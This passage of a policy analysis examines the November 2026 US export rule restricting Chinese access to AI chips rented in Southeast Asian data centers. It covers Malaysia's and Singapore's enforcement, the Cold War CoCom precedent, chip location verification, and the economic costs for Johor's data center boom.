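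BIS could also rely on its older licence requirement, which it says covers exports "for" companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. A Malaysian operator that buys 10,000 chips to fill a seven-year contract with one Chinese tenant is arguably buying them for that tenant. The argument is much weaker against a cloud company that rents spare chips to whoever wants them, and such a company probably has the better case under the old rules. The legality of clusters built to order is less certain.

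BIS added to the confusion on 31 May 2026 with guidance confirming the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad. Beijing criticized the guidance, but lawyers told the South China Morning Post that it was more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* notes that BIS told genuine data center operators they could keep using the chips they already had until further notice, provided they otherwise followed the rules. BIS also reminded companies that they can voluntarily report their own violations.

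To get a licence by February, an operator with a Chinese tenant has to describe its existing service to BIS, which may regard that service as a past violation. If the operator continues the service without telling BIS, it risks losing access to new chips. Dropping the tenant avoids that risk but could mean breaking a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Chip factories and packagers

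A Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia's chips might instead have its own designs made at an advanced foreign factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for chip factories and for the companies that package and test finished chips. The presumption that advanced chips are controlled AI chips doesn't apply to designers on an approved or authorized list. The November rule makes it harder for other designers to overcome this presumption if they or their ultimate parent are in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the stricter treatment by ordering through a subsidiary in Japan.

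### Ownership and authorship

The rule depends on suppliers and operators knowing who their customers are, which can be hard to establish. *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), a note by the law firm Parker Poe on the suspended rule about companies owned by firms on US restricted lists, says no commercial screening tool can add up ownership stakes across those lists. European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may also forbid companies to obtain the data they need.

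Section 744.24 is easier to apply in one respect, because a supplier has to find only the company at the top of the chain, without adding up minority stakes held by different listed firms. The knowledge standard also protects a supplier that investigated properly and found nothing. But both features help honest companies more than they help BIS. If a Chinese lab rents through a well-disguised front company, everyone in the supply chain may lack knowledge of it, and then no supplier needs a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology describes renting as a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips, and using a front company is now the easiest way for them to keep renting.

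Others object to how the government made the rule. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Who drafted the text probably makes little difference to its legal force, since BIS issued it under its own powers. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's export rules from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court, so an opponent would mainly have to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The more serious worry is that BIS officials, who have to decide what counts as a linked data center or as indirect access, may not know what the drafters intended. But the Treasury has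 long experience of tracing ownership from running the US sanctions programmes, and a rule backed by the National Security Council may be harder for companies to remove through lobbying.

Congress could still supersede the rule with legislation. In November 2026, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported growing bipartisan anger at Nvidia. BIS can also change the threshold or the definition of linked data centers after reading the comments. Its first licence decisions may show more about how strict the control is than any amendment would, but they will probably stay confidential.

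## Host-country controls: local law, monitoring and security agreements

Malaysian officials can search a warehouse in Johor if Malaysian law allows it, but American officials can't. A host government that used such powers well could prevent much of the Chinese access to chips that US restrictions are meant to prevent, and Washington could then allow more chips into that country with less risk. Local controls work much better against smuggling than against renting, though, because a smuggler usually has to lie to local customs, while a Chinese company that rents chips may break no local law.

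### What strong controls require

A host government first needs a law that covers transshipment (chips changing ships in its ports) and transit (chips crossing its territory on the way elsewhere), as well as ordinary exports. If the law omits both, a smuggler can send a crate of chips from Taiwan through a free-trade zone to Hong Kong without breaking the host country's law.

Customs officers have to find the smuggled chips, and prosecutors need an offence that covers what the smuggler did. Someone also has to check who owns the buyer, who rents the chips, and whether the chips are still on site a year later.

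| Local control | Against smuggling | Against renting to Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for export, reexport and transit | Strong, if customs enforces it | None, because the chips stay |
| Record of chip imports | Shows how many chips should be in the country | Little |
| Ownership and tenant checks | Can expose front companies | Strong, if the law restricts tenants |
| Inspection of installed chips | Shows that chips are missing | Little, unless inspectors also see customer records |

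Ownership is probably the hardest thing to check, partly because Chinese technology firms often reorganize their holding companies. Fulcrum argues that many Southeast Asian governments are willing to trace ownership but lack the expertise and staff.

### The CoCom precedent

Washington faced a similar problem in the Cold War. The United States and 16 allies coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc and China through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, but goods could still leak through countries outside the group. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a report by the bodies that advise the US government on science, lists five elements that CoCom wanted these countries to adopt:

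- import certificates and proof of delivery;
- control over reexports of goods from CoCom countries;
- control over the country's own exports of similar goods;
- cooperation with checks before a licence and after a shipment;
- cooperation on enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act required the United States to give easier licensing, like that for CoCom members, to countries with comparable controls. American officials divided this reward into nine benefits and granted them step by step as a country made progress.

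| Country | First benefit | Benefits by December 1990, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 |

Singapore received two benefits on 21 October 1987 and no others in the next three years. One made it easier to sell Singapore certain lower-level goods, but a general licence for the non-communist world soon covered nearly all of them. The other applied only to sales to government agencies. Singapore received none of the benefits that the National Academies considered of significant value, so its private companies gained very little.

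Finland started two months earlier and had eight benefits by July 1989. Officials tied benefits to progress, so they may have thought Finland's controls were better. Europeans who met an American delegation in 1986 often made a similar distinction, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*. They saw Singapore and Malaysia as a bigger problem than neutral countries such as Austria and Sweden, which had recently adopted controls like CoCom's.

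Even willing governments moved slowly. South Korea signed an agreement with Washington in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and the first benefits were due in late 1990. Governments also had little to lose by refusing. The National Academies found "no real penalty for noncooperation", and most of CoCom's other members rarely restricted sales to countries outside the group.

In 1987, the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* called monitoring exports to third countries the weakest link in the system. It warned that a country might stay outside the system as an "island of unrestricted trading activity", and said that only strict controls on exports to that country could prevent this. Today, the Philippines could profit by staying outside if Chinese tenants leave Malaysia.

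US rewards and penalties matter more to host countries now than they did in 1987. In the 1980s, Japan and several European countries made goods as sophisticated as American ones, so a buyer could often avoid US rules by choosing another supplier. Today, nearly every advanced AI chip falls under US jurisdiction.

### Malaysia's permit and its limits

Malaysia was the first Southeast Asian host country to act. In July 2025, the same month the American draft rule on Malaysia and Thailand became public, it began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. On paper, this meets two of CoCom's demands, control over reexports and over goods in transit.

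The permit does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia. On 12 November 2026, reporters asked the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. Johari said that if the company bought GPUs for its own data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

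The government's position changed quickly over the next two weeks:

- On 12 November Johari also said that Malaysia was considering a law on data centers. Companies planning to build one would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in.
- On 13 November the ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had reexported chips from Malaysia.
- On 16 November BIS announced its rule.
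- By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, and Johari told data center operators to comply with the American rule.
- On 24 November, a day after BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, the ministry said that Malaysia's investment agency would advise all operators not to host, lease space to or serve them.

The proposed law would help mainly against smuggling. If a company declares 20,000 GPUs and inspectors later find 12,000, they know to ask about the other 8,000. As Johari described it, though, the law would make applicants name a data center's operator but not its customers, so it would not reveal an arrangement common in Johor, where a respectable company operates the data center and ByteDance is the customer.

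The plan also seems aimed at new projects. Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects by November 2026, and 55 were already operating, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), an article in Singapore's Business Times. If the law covered only new applications, it would miss nearly all the chips now in the country.

The advice on blacklisted companies applies to existing sites and covers services as well as chips, but it is only advice, and it concerns seven named companies. A Chinese tenant that is not on the list can keep operating as far as Malaysia is concerned, and a listed one can try to return under a new name. Press reports placed one of the seven, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary PT Megaspeed International, in Malaysia, but the ministry said it had no record of the company there.

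Johari also said that nobody had yet shown the Malaysian government that tenants reexported chips in breach of US rules, and that it would need shipping manifests before it could act (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). It is fair for a government to ask for evidence before it accuses a company, but the request is less persuasive because Malaysian customs, which issues the permits and sees the import declarations, already holds some of the best evidence.

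### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore has the most developed system of the four Southeast Asian countries on the BIS list. Its strategic goods law has long covered transshipment and transit, and Singaporean police have joined BIS agents in inspecting Megaspeed.

But Singapore does not treat a breach of American rules as a crime in itself. Its government told parliament in February 2025 that it enforces export controls agreed among many countries and has no legal duty to enforce those of a single foreign country. This helps explain why prosecutors charged the three men in the server case with fraud. Lying to a supplier about where a server will end up is an offence in Singapore, regardless of US law. Prosecutors there would find it much harder to charge a buyer who told the supplier the truth.

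Singapore took the same position in its reply to the November rule. In a joint statement that Garekar quotes, two ministries said they did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws, but they promised action only against "those who flout our laws". They also said they were exploring with American officials how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, which sounds like a request for something close to the exemption that American operators have.

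Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and would examine data centers more closely because it did not want the country to become a transshipment hub. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, also reports that Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in the year at the FBI's request. They found unused server racks without GPUs, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

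Only a host government can send officials into a building to look for chips, as Indonesia did in this raid. But the officials came only after the FBI had asked, and the empty racks they found do not show where the chips went. Routine inspections would have a better chance of finding chips before they leave.

### Why the Gulf received agreements

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have had very different treatment. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American operators. If the UAE imported 500,000 GB300s in one year, that would be 38 times what the AI Diffusion Rule's standard national cap would have allowed over three years.

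The first approvals for local companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That is still more than two and a half times the standard cap for each company.

In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against diversion, and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. G42 had already been removing Chinese equipment from its systems when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. The Commerce Department made the 2025 approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements but published few details, so outsiders can't judge how strict the requirements are.

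The obvious explanation for the difference would be that the Gulf is safer, but the public evidence for this is thin. American officials and members of Congress had worried for years about G42's links to Chinese companies. Other explanations fit better:

- BIS had required licences for both Gulf countries since 2023, so they had a strong reason to bargain. Malaysian companies could buy chips without a licence until November 2026, and Washington had much less to offer them.
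- The Gulf states could negotiate for a few state-backed companies on a few large sites. Malaysia has 117 approved projects with many private owners and tenants.
- The Gulf states offered very large investments in the United States, which Malaysia and Thailand could not match.
- Chinese companies were already large tenants in Southeast Asia. A Gulf government could promise to keep them out of a campus that did not yet exist, but Malaysia would have to evict paying customers.

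The Gulf agreements set the terms on which Washington would grant licences, which were still required. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia now face licence requirements too, so they are in roughly the same position as the UAE before its deal, and the November rule could lead to similar negotiations.

American companies can get chips into Southeast Asia more easily than into the Gulf. Microsoft had to obtain licences for the chips it sent to the UAE, but it can now equip a data center in Johor without one as long as its suppliers report the shipments. In both regions, the US government trusts American operators more than local ones. The main difference is for local operators, because the UAE's G42 has a government to negotiate for it, while a private Malaysian operator has to apply on its own.

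### How much BIS can check itself

BIS is a small agency for the amount of trade it oversees. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million to cover chips, machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods. In fiscal 2023 it carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that goods are where they should be. CNAS reported in June 2025 that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

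If that officer visited two data centers a week, seeing each of Malaysia's 55 operating sites once would take more than six months and leave no time for Singapore, Thailand or any product other than chips. Tan notes in the Carnegie Endowment article on cloud controls that the Government Accountability Office already considered BIS stretched thin by hardware controls alone. The November rule adds licence applications from five countries, monthly shipment reports and the new reviews of Chinese tenants.

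More money would help, but an American officer would still need the host government's consent to visit. According to the 1987 National Academies study, if an allied government's direct controls did not deter questionable sales, American controls from far away were unlikely to do better. This is too pessimistic for AI chips, because BIS can cut off an operator's future supply without visiting the country. It is more accurate about finding out what the operator has done, which BIS needs to know before it can decide whom to cut off.

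### Locating and counting chips

Technology could make up for some of the missing inspectors. One proposal is location verification, in which a chip proves roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. At the speed of light in optical fibre, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of round-trip delay.

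If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is within about 300 kilometres of the server, so it could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen. Because no signal travels faster than light, a smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up enough to make a distant chip seem close.

A slow answer proves much less, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to respond might be in Shenzhen or in Johor behind a badly routed connection. If no answer comes, the chip might be in China, broken, or on a network kept offline for security. Location verification can clear honest owners with little effort and help inspectors decide whom to visit, but it can't prove smuggling by itself. It also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a machine in Johor that answers in the chip's place.

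Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that can show which country a chip is in, but installing it is optional, so smugglers will leave it off. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory for exported advanced chips. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to set the requirement and obliged exporters to report signs of diversion.

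A simpler aid is a chip inventory, in which BIS or the host government keeps a list of serial numbers for each site and inspectors check a random sample. If a data center should have 10,000 chips and 4 per cent are missing, an inspector who looks for 75 randomly chosen chips has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Smaller thefts take more checks to detect. If only 0.4 per cent are missing, the inspector needs to look for about 750 chips to have the same chance.

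The inspector must choose the sample and check the chips themselves, not just the labels on the boxes. Faking a test in which each chip signs a message with its own key would be much harder than misleading an officer like the one Ting-Wei Sun lied to in the Supermicro case.

Location verification and physical inspections can confirm where a chip is, but not who is renting it. A chip that ByteDance rents in Johor would pass both checks because it is still in its rack there. Monitoring rented compute therefore requires knowing the customer's name.

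### Checking cloud customers

Cloud providers know who signs the contract, who pays, and how much computing power each customer uses. They can check the customer's name against the Entity List and ask for proof of ownership. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations that tried to reach restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, so a simple name check might have caught some of them. But renting was widely considered legal then, so these customers had little reason to hide their identities, whereas now they do have a reason.

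Tan points out that a customer can hide its location with a virtual private network. If it also uses front companies to split its work among several providers, each provider sees only a small customer with valid documents. Only an authority that received data from all the providers could notice that these customers had the same owner, and neither Malaysia nor the United States has published plans for a register that would combine such data.

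Tan suggests starting with companies already on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing a customer once it exceeds a set amount of compute. This is sensible because checking a small customer costs about as much as checking a large one, but large customers pose most of the danger. A provider that rents 20 chips to each of 1,000 customers should not have to trace the ownership of them all.

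American law does not yet impose a general duty of this kind on cloud companies, though the Remote Access Security Act could lead to one if the Senate passes it. Until then, the main pressure to check customers comes from the November rule, which has little effect on operators that need no new chips.

A host government could fill this gap by requiring data centers to record their large customers and those customers' owners. This requirement would be the most valuable addition to Malaysia's proposed law, but also the hardest to pass, because it would expose some of the industry's biggest customers.

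### Threats and rewards

The penalties with which BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" would hurt very different groups:

| Threat | Whom it would hurt |
|---|---|
| New licence requirements for advanced chips | Data centers in countries not yet on the list |
| Lower status in the US export control system | Buyers of many other controlled American goods |
| Import restrictions | Exporters, most of whom have nothing to do with chips |
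| Entity List designations and temporary export bans | The companies involved in evasion |

A licence requirement is no longer much of a threat to Malaysia, which already faces one, though BIS could still refuse more licences for exports there. Singapore has more to lose from a lower status because it belongs to the partner group A:6. Import restrictions would be the harshest step and the least credible, since American chip companies depend on factories in Malaysia and Singapore to package and test their products.

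BIS's summary of the rule does not say what counts as tolerating evasion. A government might refuse to investigate smugglers, it might lack a law that allows it to, as Johari said of Malaysia, or it might have a good law but too few customs officers. A threat could change the mind of a government that refuses to investigate, and perhaps speed up legislation where the law is missing, but it will not provide trained investigators. If Fulcrum is right that capacity is the main constraint in the region, American training and shared intelligence would help more there than a tariff. Singapore's complaint that US agencies had barely helped its server investigation suggests that Washington has neglected this kind of help.

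Host countries have reacted fastest to threats. Malaysia introduced its permit under American pressure in 2025, and in November 2026 it had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, then opened an investigation within a week. The scandal over Megaspeed and Nvidia was also prominent in the news that week, so the change can't be attributed to the rule alone. Most of what followed was announcements and advice, and it is too early to know whether they will lead to inspections and prosecutions.

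Rewards have worked more slowly but seem to have led to larger changes. Finland and Switzerland adopted controls good enough to qualify for almost every benefit under section 5(k), and G42 gave up Chinese suppliers to get American chips. But these cases were favourable, because Finland and Switzerland already had capable administrations and G42 wanted something that only American companies could sell it. Singapore's two benefits were nearly worthless, and its case shows the risk of making the reward too small.

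BIS listed Malaysia despite its permit, so Malaysia has so far had little reason to expect a reward. CoCom's five elements would be a reasonable starting point for a standard that countries could meet to get off the list. For data centers, the standard would also include a register of large tenants and regular inspections of installed chips. BIS could grant the benefits in stages, as it did under section 5(k), beginning with faster licences for operators that accept inspections. The "trusted access" talks Singapore has asked for would be a natural place to try this, because Singapore already has most of the laws and officials it would need.

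## What tightening costs as regional computing grows

Customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts of data center capacity in Johor at the end of 2023 and more than 2,300 by August 2026, according to figures from the research firm Structure Research cited by Wallstreetcn. An American restriction that would have disrupted a few projects in 2023 would now affect a large industry, its banks and the Malaysian power grid.

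### How big Johor has become

Johor's data center industry grew mainly because Singapore, across a narrow strait, paused approvals for new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Land in Johor costs a twentieth to a fiftieth as much as in Singapore, and electricity about half, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Structure Research now considers Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam the most important area for large data centers in Asia-Pacific, though it says the area is less open to newcomers than in 2024.

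Published figures for Johor's data centre capacity differ widely, mostly because consultancies count projects at different stages. Fortune (2025) put it at over 1,500 megawatts for 2024, but BeBeez quotes the consultancy DC Byte as finding only 487 megawatts in operation in July 2025. For 2026, Huxiu reports figures from Cushman & Wakefield, AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reports JLL's, and BusinessToday's *Johor Propels Malaysia In Asia Pacific* (2026) reports Knight Frank's.

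| Consultancy | Stage of the projects | Megawatts in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| DC Byte, July 2025 | Live | 487 |
| DC Byte, July 2025 | Under construction | 324 |
| Cushman & Wakefield, mid-2026 | Live | 1,110 |
| Cushman & Wakefield, mid-2026 | Under construction | 602 |
| Structure Research, 2026 | Contracted | over 2,300 |
| JLL, July 2026 | Total if all planned projects go ahead | 7,000 |
| Knight Frank, 2026 | Pipeline | 8,542 |

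Cushman & Wakefield found that live capacity grew 24 per cent in half a year and that only 0.7 per cent was vacant. But data centers use much less electricity than they reserve. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had approved 59 data center projects totaling 8,300 megawatts and connected 4,500 megawatts, but the sites were drawing only 1,054. Much of the boom therefore still consists of reservations, which cost less to cancel than buildings do.

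OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, runs about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). At that rate, Johor's live capacity could power roughly 550,000 of these chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, if it held nothing else, though it also holds many ordinary servers. The chips allowed under the AI Diffusion Rule's standard national cap, which was meant to last Malaysia three years, would have used only about 40 megawatts.

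### Who depends on Chinese customers

In Garcia Herrero's base case, 32 per cent of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a link to China. This figure includes a site only if its owner or tenant is publicly known to be Chinese or tied to China. The upper bound of 63 per cent also includes every site whose tenant is unknown.

Nobody outside the industry can identify the tenants of roughly 31 per cent of the capacity. If those tenants were linked to China as often as the known ones, the China-linked share of all capacity would be 46 per cent. It might be higher, because a Chinese tenant has more reason to stay anonymous than, for example, a Japanese bank. Garcia Herrero puts the share in Malaysia and Thailand above 45 per cent even without assumptions about unidentified tenants.

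These percentages are better used as a guide to how many landlords and lenders the November rule could hurt, since they do not measure how much AI computing Chinese firms do in the region. They include a building with a Chinese-linked owner even if an American company rents it, and they count a megawatt of ordinary web servers the same as a megawatt of Blackwell chips.

Groups of banks have provided $48 billion in syndicated loans for data centers in the region since 2023. Southeast Asian banks account for 31 per cent of this lending, European banks for 19 per cent and Chinese banks for 12 per cent. Garcia Herrero can tie only $3.6 billion to projects that get more than 80 per cent of their revenue from Chinese-linked sources, but attributes the low figure to scarce data. If the loans were distributed in the same proportions as capacity in the base case, about $15 billion would have gone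 to sites with a link to China.

The $48 billion is the total raised, not the expected loss. A lender loses money only if the borrower can't find another tenant and the building sells for less than the outstanding loan.

The owners are more exposed than the banks. Bridge and DayOne, the two largest operators with Chinese ties, hold 35 per cent of the capacity of the region's ten biggest operators. Their main link to China is ByteDance. American private equity firms own four of the ten, and all four owners are considering a sale. The November rule may lower the price they get, which would shift some of its cost to American investors.

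### The timing problem

A government that restricts chip exports to a country early disrupts few projects, but it has little evidence that the country is a problem. If it waits for evidence, companies keep building data centers, and the restriction then leaves them with empty buildings, unpaid loans and broken contracts. Johor from 2023 to 2026 is a good test of this trade-off.

| Date | Data centers in Johor | Public evidence | American action |
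|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Under 400 MW contracted | A few reports of Chinese firms renting chips abroad | BIS adds more than 40 countries to its chip controls, but not Malaysia |
| July 2025 | 487 MW live, 324 MW under construction | Reports of large Chinese tenants and a fraud case in Singapore | Officials draft a rule for Malaysia and Thailand but do not issue it |
| August 2026 | Over 2,300 MW contracted | Estimates of about a million rented H100-equivalents; the accusation against Moonshot | BIS investigates rentals in the region |
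| November 2026 | Still growing | Still no published diversion rate | BIS lists Malaysia and restricts large rentals |

If the cost of disruption rises in proportion to contracted capacity, acting in late 2023 would have cost about 17 per cent as much as acting in 2026 (400 divided by 2,300). On this measure alone, early action was the better choice if officials saw more than a 17 per cent chance that they would eventually have to act.

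This calculation leaves out two large factors. Chinese firms used the chips in the meantime, which favours acting early. But an early restriction might have prevented much of the later growth, including data centers that serve only Malaysians or Americans. If the restriction had then proved unnecessary, Malaysia would have lost an industry with no benefit to show for it.

Washington also had an option between doing nothing and cutting off supply. BIS could have extended its October 2023 licence requirement to Malaysia, with the same presumption of approval that Saudi Arabia received. It would then have learned who was buying chips while Johor's data centre industry was still small. It would not have seen every tenant, but it would probably have had better evidence by 2025, with fairly little burden on local companies.

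Waiting brought better evidence on renting. The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* described the connection in April 2025, and by mid-2026 analysts had independent estimates. Waiting did much less to improve the public evidence on smuggling.

Banks and developers had warnings too. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported on 31 August 2026 that American controls could soon extend to remote use. Six weeks later, seven banks lent DayOne another 15 billion ringgit ($3.7 billion) for Johor, doubling the financing package to 30 billion ringgit (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). The banks may have doubted that the rule would come, or expected other tenants to fill the space. Either way, they took a risk that anyone following the news could see, and the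 US government has little reason to protect them from it.

Small suppliers and the Malaysian utility, by contrast, could not easily refuse to serve projects that their own government had approved. BIS could have reduced their losses by letting existing rental contracts run to an agreed date while blocking new chips for those contracts. Its 90-day transition is short compared with contracts of five to seven years. But a long transition would have let Chinese labs keep using some of the world's best chips while AI is improving quickly.

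### The first weeks of the rule

Ronit Jain, head of the New York start-up Liquid Compute, says data centers across Asia are offering American buyers computing power they had meant for Chinese customers. Jain named no buyers or sellers. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to Liquid Compute's index.

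That is a drop of 7 per cent, but the price was still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier. The index does not show how much of the drop the rule caused. Liquid Compute is also building an exchange for computing power, so it would benefit from an active market. Buyers still have to wait 26 to 40 weeks for newly ordered B300s, a wait that would probably have shortened if demand had collapsed.

Supply to the region has tightened abruptly. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai that Nvidia had notified partners, including Dell and Super Micro, that it would temporarily suspend server shipments to the four listed Southeast Asian countries. Yicai Global also reports that lenders, citing due diligence, delayed a loan extension for a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients.

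A property consultant cited in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) says investors in Johor have become more selective but have not fled. The consultant expects trouble for projects that depend on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data center project thinks up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia may never materialize.

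That would be a huge cut, but some of the lost capacity existed only on paper. The same source says operators reserved large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients, to lock in the price, and expected a profit even if they had to pay a penalty for not using it. Cancelled leases would be clearer evidence of lasting damage, and Garcia Herrero lists them among the signs to watch, along with Malaysia's server imports and American licence decisions on Chinese tenants.

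### Lost sales and leaked compute

When BIS blocks a chip from going to Malaysia, American companies lose a sale only if nobody else buys it. Somebody else probably will, because buyers are waiting half a year or more for chips. Nvidia can send a server it had planned for Johor to Texas or Tokyo instead. In the present shortage, the restriction therefore mostly changes where chips go, and the United States gives up little revenue while reducing the compute that Chinese firms can rent.

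Tightening will cost more in lost sales if supply catches up with demand, because a rejected Malaysian order will then be more likely to leave a chip unsold. Chinese tenants also pay well, and some of their rent ends up with American companies such as Oracle.

Delay is a separate cost, even for applicants that BIS eventually approves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data center in the United States. In the model, a three-month delay cost the center about $178 million over its lifetime, and a one-year delay cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its value. These losses are smaller than the revenue missed during the delay because the center can earn much of that revenue later.

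Southeast Asia had 2,382 megawatts under construction in mid-2026. If licensing delayed all of it by three months and each megawatt lost as much as in the American model, the region would lose about $4.2 billion. The actual loss would probably be lower, since many of these sites will not hold AI chips and American operators need no licence for most of theirs. An operator can also apply for a licence while it waits for chips. If BIS decides within six months, the licence need not delay the opening, provided suppliers accept orders from companies that don't yet have a licence.

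BIS can therefore make the rule much less burdensome just by deciding quickly. That will be difficult for such a small agency, and slow decisions would hurt honest operators as much as suspicious ones.

### What the host countries lose

Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35 per cent of all the investment it approved. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expects the rule to dampen demand for AI computing in both existing and new data centers, and thinks Malaysia will suffer most (quoted in Park, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*).

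The investment figure overstates what Malaysians would lose, because most of an AI data center's cost is computing equipment, nearly all of it imported. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the economic monitoring body for Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, found benefits for growth and jobs but limited domestic value added. Officials in the state of Selangor take a similar view and want 30 per cent local content in areas such as cooling and chip design.

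Some residents would welcome a slowdown. Malaysia's first protests against a data center complex took place in Johor this year, and the state has banned the types of data center that use the most water. Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm BMI that Johor's new data centers will need 18 per cent of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity supply by 2031, up from 6 per cent in 2026, and will use over 90 per cent of the expected increase in the peninsula's electricity generation.

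If the Chinese tenants leave, some of that power becomes available to homes and factories. But Tenaga plans to spend 43 billion ringgit on the grid, and big grid projects take five to ten years. If the utility builds the lines and the demand does not appear, its other customers may have to pay for them.

The political cost is harder to measure. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, which let Chinese customers use American chips there. The November rule makes that business much harder and also makes local companies ask Washington for the chips they need for national AI projects. Indonesia's Indosat, Malaysia's YTL and Singapore's Singtel all run or plan facilities where they promise to keep data in the country, and none of these companies qualifies for the American exemption.

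In return, Washington gets more influence over governments that want chips, because they currently have nowhere else to buy comparable ones. The United States is also Malaysia's largest foreign investor, which adds to its influence there. That influence could shrink if these governments decide that American supply is unreliable and start paying for alternatives. Washington could limit that risk without giving up much by granting faster licences to national projects that have no large Chinese customer.

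### Chinese chips and "token factories"

A data center in Johor that cannot get Nvidia chips could order Chinese ones. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75 per cent below an H100. An operator would need 2.2 to 4 of these chips to match one H100, and probably more electricity, which is scarce in Johor. The operator would also have to rewrite software.

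Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare. SMIC's factories have limited space and must also make phone and car chips. The insider quoted by Yicai expects Chinese internet companies to fill their new data centers at home with domestic servers next year, even if this is slower and less profitable. Every chip Huawei exports to Malaysia is one that a Chinese lab cannot use. If Washington's aim is to limit Chinese compute, a few such exports would help in the short run, but they would also give Huawei foreign customers and experience.

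Chinese companies can instead keep the chips at home and sell the chips' output. A "token factory" runs AI models in China and charges foreign customers by the token. The Chinese company Runjian launched one in Nanning, near the Vietnamese border, in July 2026 and signed agreements with Indonesian and Malaysian partners. In *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?*, an article for the state outlet China Economic Net, Fu (2026) reports that questions travel to Nanning over a dedicated line and only the answers come back.

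The service is attractive because a small Indonesian firm can use it without importing or building anything, and pays only for what it uses. The work also suits China's weaker chips, and the November rule does not cover the service.

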